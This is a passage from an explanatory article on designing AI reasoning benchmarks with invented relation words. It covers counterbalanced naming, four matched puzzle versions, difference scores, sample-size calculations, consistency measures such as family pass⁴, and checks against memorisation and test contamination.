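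Their generator also has difficulty settings. Easy conversations about general rules use chains of 5 to 10 properties, and hard ones use 10 to 20, with more irrelevant facts. Some irrelevant facts are plainly unrelated, while others share words with facts that matter. Both kinds would suit a puzzle about directions, as long as all four versions contain the same ones. The facts should also appear in random order, so that reading from top to bottom isn't enough to solve the puzzle.

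A writer who generates items can also make a new set whenever the old one becomes public. This works only if different sets give similar scores. Sadhu and colleagues tested eight models on 20 separately generated sets of easy conversations, and the choice of set accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

### Making the invented words

Cohn and Blackwell's program made words from the three-letter sequences in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, choosing each new letter based on the two before it. After "th", for instance, "e" is much more likely than "w". The researchers kept only seven-letter words at least two edits away from every word in an English dictionary, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one letter. "Blims" and "torks" would both be too close, because "blimp" and "forks" are one edit away.

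DERELAB's method keeps separate letter statistics for the beginning, middle and end of a word, so a cluster that only ends English words, like "-rth", is unlikely to start an invented one. The program can also set a word's ending to make it look like a noun or an adjective. Filters then remove real English words, repeated characters and unpronounceable consonant strings.

These filters miss words that the two-edit rule would catch. For example, DERELAB includes "Atool", which can stand for a kind of tool. A model could guess that from the spelling, so it makes sense to use both sets of filters.

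The invented words should also differ clearly from each other. Cohn and Blackwell found that about ten models sometimes answered with relations that don't exist. The standard names in RCC-8 include TPP and TPPi, and o4-mini once answered "TPPPi". Such an answer could be a copying slip rather than a mistake in reasoning. QSTRBench uses words as different as "asharge", "extrave", "therine" and "delizzy", which make this kind of slip less likely.

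No filter can guarantee that a word suggests nothing, and the choice of names made a large difference to QwQ-32B's performance on renamed Blocksworld. The writer should therefore counterbalance the names so that each word stands for each relation equally often. With four words, this takes four sets of names. In the first set "asharge" means clockwise, in the second it means anticlockwise, and the other words rotate in the same way. If "therine" sounds like "opposite", it will help in one set and mislead in the other three, and the writer can measure the effect by comparing the sets.

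### Writing the four versions

In this example item, Ana is clockwise from Bo, Bo is opposite Cy, and Cy is clockwise from Dee. Clockwise and opposite combine to give anticlockwise, so Ana is anticlockwise from Cy. Combining this with the third fact gives Ana's position relative to Dee, which is "same" under the usual rules and "opposite" under the changed ones.

The invented versions use "asharge" for clockwise, "extrave" for anticlockwise, "therine" for opposite and "delizzy" for same. The facts are then that Ana is asharge to Bo, Bo is therine to Cy and Cy is asharge to Dee.

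| | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | same | opposite |
| Invented words | delizzy | therine |

The right answer is never the first, last or most common relation in the facts. All four versions have three facts and two steps.

The familiar and invented prompts should also be the same length. Each should list all the results in the table, even the obvious ones, and use the same sentences with only the relation words changed. An invented version that explains its words ("asharge means a quarter turn clockwise") would be longer and would let the model translate the puzzle back into familiar words. The familiar versions need an instruction to follow the listed rules even where they conflict with ordinary directions, and the invented versions need a sentence of similar length.

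Matching tokens is harder because models split text differently. Cohn and Blackwell sent identical prompts to every model, but the number of input tokens varied, and Grok 4 split the text most finely. A writer can invent a few hundred words, count their tokens for each model in the test, and choose words that break into about as many pieces as "clockwise" and "opposite" do. If no good match exists, the results should include the token counts for both the invented and the familiar words.

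The prompt should ask the model to work through the problem and put its answer on the last line. Every version should also list the four permitted answers, because such a list removed most of Gemma 4 31B's gap on the harder family puzzles.

### Scoring the difference

Let *a* and *b* be a model's accuracy on the usual rules in familiar and invented words, and let *c* and *d* be the same for the changed rules. Three differences then separate the effects:

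- *a* − *b* is the cost of new words.
- *b* − *d* is the cost of the new rules.
- *d* − *c* is the harm that familiar wording does when the rules have changed.

Suppose a model scores 95% on *a*, 90% on *b*, 60% on *c* and 85% on *d*. Its score falls 5 points when the words are new (*a* to *b*), another 5 when the rules change too (*b* to *d*), and another 25 when the familiar words return but the new rules stay (*d* to *c*). Together these make up the 35-point drop from *a* to *c*. The model follows the new rules 85% of the time when the words are unfamiliar, but a writer who tested only *a* and *c* wouldn't see this and might conclude that it can't follow them.

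The first and third differences each compare the same rules in different words, so the difficulty of the rules cancels out. The second difference compares different rules, and one set may be harder than the other. The changed rules for directions may be easier in one respect, because any relation combined with itself gives "same". Using several sets of changed rules would make *b* − *d* depend less on the quirks of any one set.

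Familiar words may also make a puzzle easier to follow, even when their meanings mislead. This would offset some of the harm from the misleading meanings, so *d* − *c* would understate that harm.

Some published experiments fit these formulas. In Unpuzzles, for example, *d* − *c* is the gain from retelling the easy versions. In the experiment that swapped the meanings of programming symbols, the version in unfamiliar letters can serve as both *b* and *d*, because a swap doesn't create a new structure. This puts the harm from familiar symbols at about 79 points for QwQ-32B, 20 for GPT-5-mini and 2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

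Wrong answers can also help separate reasoning from memory. Under the changed rules, each item has three wrong answers, one of which would be correct under the usual rules. If that answer makes up a much larger share of the errors with familiar words than with invented ones, the model is probably relying on what it learned about directions. The DREM chains didn't allow this analysis because they had only two possible answers.

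A random guess is right a quarter of the time here. Guessing is much less of a concern when a solver has to list every possible relation, as in QSTRBench, because eight relations give 255 possible lists.

### How many items a test needs

Measured accuracy varies by chance, so a small test can miss a real difference or suggest one that isn't there. The usual formula for the number of items in each version is

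n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that the test will report a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. To tell 90% from 80%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196. About 200 items per version are enough.

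Smaller differences need many more. The table applies the formula to the model in the last example:

| Difference | Size (points) | Margin of error with 200 items per version | Items needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* − *b* | 5 | ±5.1 | 430 |
| *b* − *d* | 5 | ±6.5 | 680 |
| *d* − *c* | 25 | ±8.4 | 50 |

With 200 items, only the harm from familiar wording would clearly exceed chance variation. Rao and colleagues used 50 problems for each operator at each depth. A test of that size would miss a real difference between 90% and 80% about 70% of the time. Their finding of no significant difference between XOR and ZENT at depth 5 therefore doesn't rule out a modest one.

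Pairing can reduce the number of items needed. If every version uses the same chains, the writer can compare results chain by chain, and only the chains that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other count towards the difference in accuracy. If *s* is the share of such chains and *g* is the difference in accuracy, the number of pairs needed is about 7.84 × (*s* − *g*²) / *g*².

Suppose a model gets 12% of the chains right only in the first version and 2% right only in the second. The difference is still 10 points, but *s* is 0.14 and the test needs only about 100 pairs. If success in one version is independent of success in the other, accuracies of 90% and 80% give an *s* of 0.26. The test then needs 196 pairs, so pairing doesn't reduce the sample size. Rao and colleagues drew the values for XOR and ZENT separately, so they couldn't benefit from pairing.

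The formulas assume chains are independent. Fifty chains, each written with four sets of names, give 200 items, but these aren't independent because a model that fails a chain under one set will often fail it under the others. If the correlation between results for the same chain is 0.5, the 200 items carry about as much information as 80 independent ones.

### Scoring consistency

An average can also hide unreliable answers. On the hardest calculus in QSTRBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 78% over three runs, but it answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three.

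Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test around this problem in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). It has 544 simple questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as the wording or the objects but keep the logic. Their main measure, family pass⁴, gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

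The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their family pass⁴ scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. All five scored 100% on a more lenient measure that requires only one success in four attempts.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families (family pass⁴). If its errors had been scattered at random, the second figure would have been only about 70% (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families, where they reflect a repeated difficulty more than occasional bad luck.

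The exam provides little evidence about logic puzzles, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, such as misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less on these questions than on those using text and symbols. The category closest to an invented puzzle requires models to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning, but it has only eight families.

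The scores also don't show how often models fail simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required the failure to look absurd. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, used a stricter rule. Its creators rejected every question that the leading models could answer (University of Sydney, 2026), which helps explain why models scored so low when the test came out.

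According to Faisal, people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, so 85.8% can't be compared with an assumed human score of 100%. The top models scored above 90.8% on the full set, but that doesn't show that people are less reliable, because the two figures cover different sets of questions.

The same measure works for the directions puzzle. A chain in invented words with four sets of names is a natural family, and a model that understands the rules should solve all four versions. The uncertainty in the score should then be calculated by family. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers did this by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the score varied.

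### Checks before trusting the scores

A model may recognise the source of a puzzle even when the names are new. One check is to remove the rules from the prompt. A model should then do no better than guessing on the version with invented words, and if it does better, the items contain other clues to the answers. Its score on the familiar version without the rules shows how much it can answer from memory, as it did for o1 on RCC-8. Another check is to search the chain of thought for phrases like "this is just compass directions", though a model may recognise the source without mentioning it.

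Evaluators should count answers cut off by a length limit separately from wrong ones. In the operator test, a low limit made a model seem unable to solve problems it could solve. High limits don't always prevent this. On the hardest calculus in QSTRBench, a Gemini model occasionally used more than 65,000 tokens of reasoning and returned no answer, and trying again solved the problem.

Tools change what a test measures. A model that can run code could write a few lines to look up each pair in the table, and its score would then mostly reflect how well it translates the puzzle into code. That skill may be worth measuring separately. Other features of the setup also affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry notes forward. The same model scored 99.9% with different connecting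 software, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

People should also try the items, because a solver can confirm that the formal rules give one answer, but not that the English sentences express those rules. "Ana is clockwise from Bo" might refer to the way Ana faces or to where she stands in a circle. If several careful readers give the same unexpected answer, the wording is probably at fault. For Humanity's First Exam, at least three of four people had to answer each original question correctly, according to Faisal. Sadhu and colleagues list the lack of human testing among DERELAB's limitations. Without such a test, it's hard to know whether an ordinary reader would agree that conflicting evidence makes an answer "unknown".

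Finally, publishing a test can spoil it, because models may be trained on its questions. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Scale Labs also keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam, to check periodically whether models have overfitted to the public ones. A test writer with a generator can produce a new set with new words and compare scores on the two sets. The four words from QSTRBench work as an illustration, but they have been public for months, so a serious test should use others.

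New items don't remove every effect of publication. If the rules or the generator are public, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The model might then do well on a new set because it was trained on this kind of puzzle.

### What scores can't settle

A correct answer to a puzzle with invented words doesn't prove that a model reasoned over the premises, although Sadhu and colleagues argue that it can only come from such reasoning. Guessing between "yes", "no" and "unknown" is right about a third of the time, and a model might also recognise the pattern of a rule with an exception. Careful design makes these explanations less likely but can't rule them out.

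A model that scored 99% on all four versions of the directions puzzle, passed every check and gave consistent answers could still have solved the puzzle in several ways. It could combine the relations one pair at a time. Under the usual rules, it could instead choose a direction for Dee and work out where everyone else faces, or add up the quarter turns and take the remainder after division by four. All three methods are valid and always give the same answer, so accuracy can't show which one the model used. Its written steps may offer a clue, but they aren't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's internal representations, as Feng and Steinhardt did, and see which answers changed.

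A low score is also hard to interpret, because it applies only to the prompt, amount of reasoning and settings used in the test. A model that scores 30% on the changed rules in invented words might succeed with another prompt, as several models did once they could write out their steps.

A model's result on one set of rules is weak evidence of how it will do on others. A model that handles four relations with fixed results may struggle when a pair of relations leaves several possibilities open or when rules have exceptions. Scale Labs similarly notes that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert performance on questions with definite answers but wouldn't by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.
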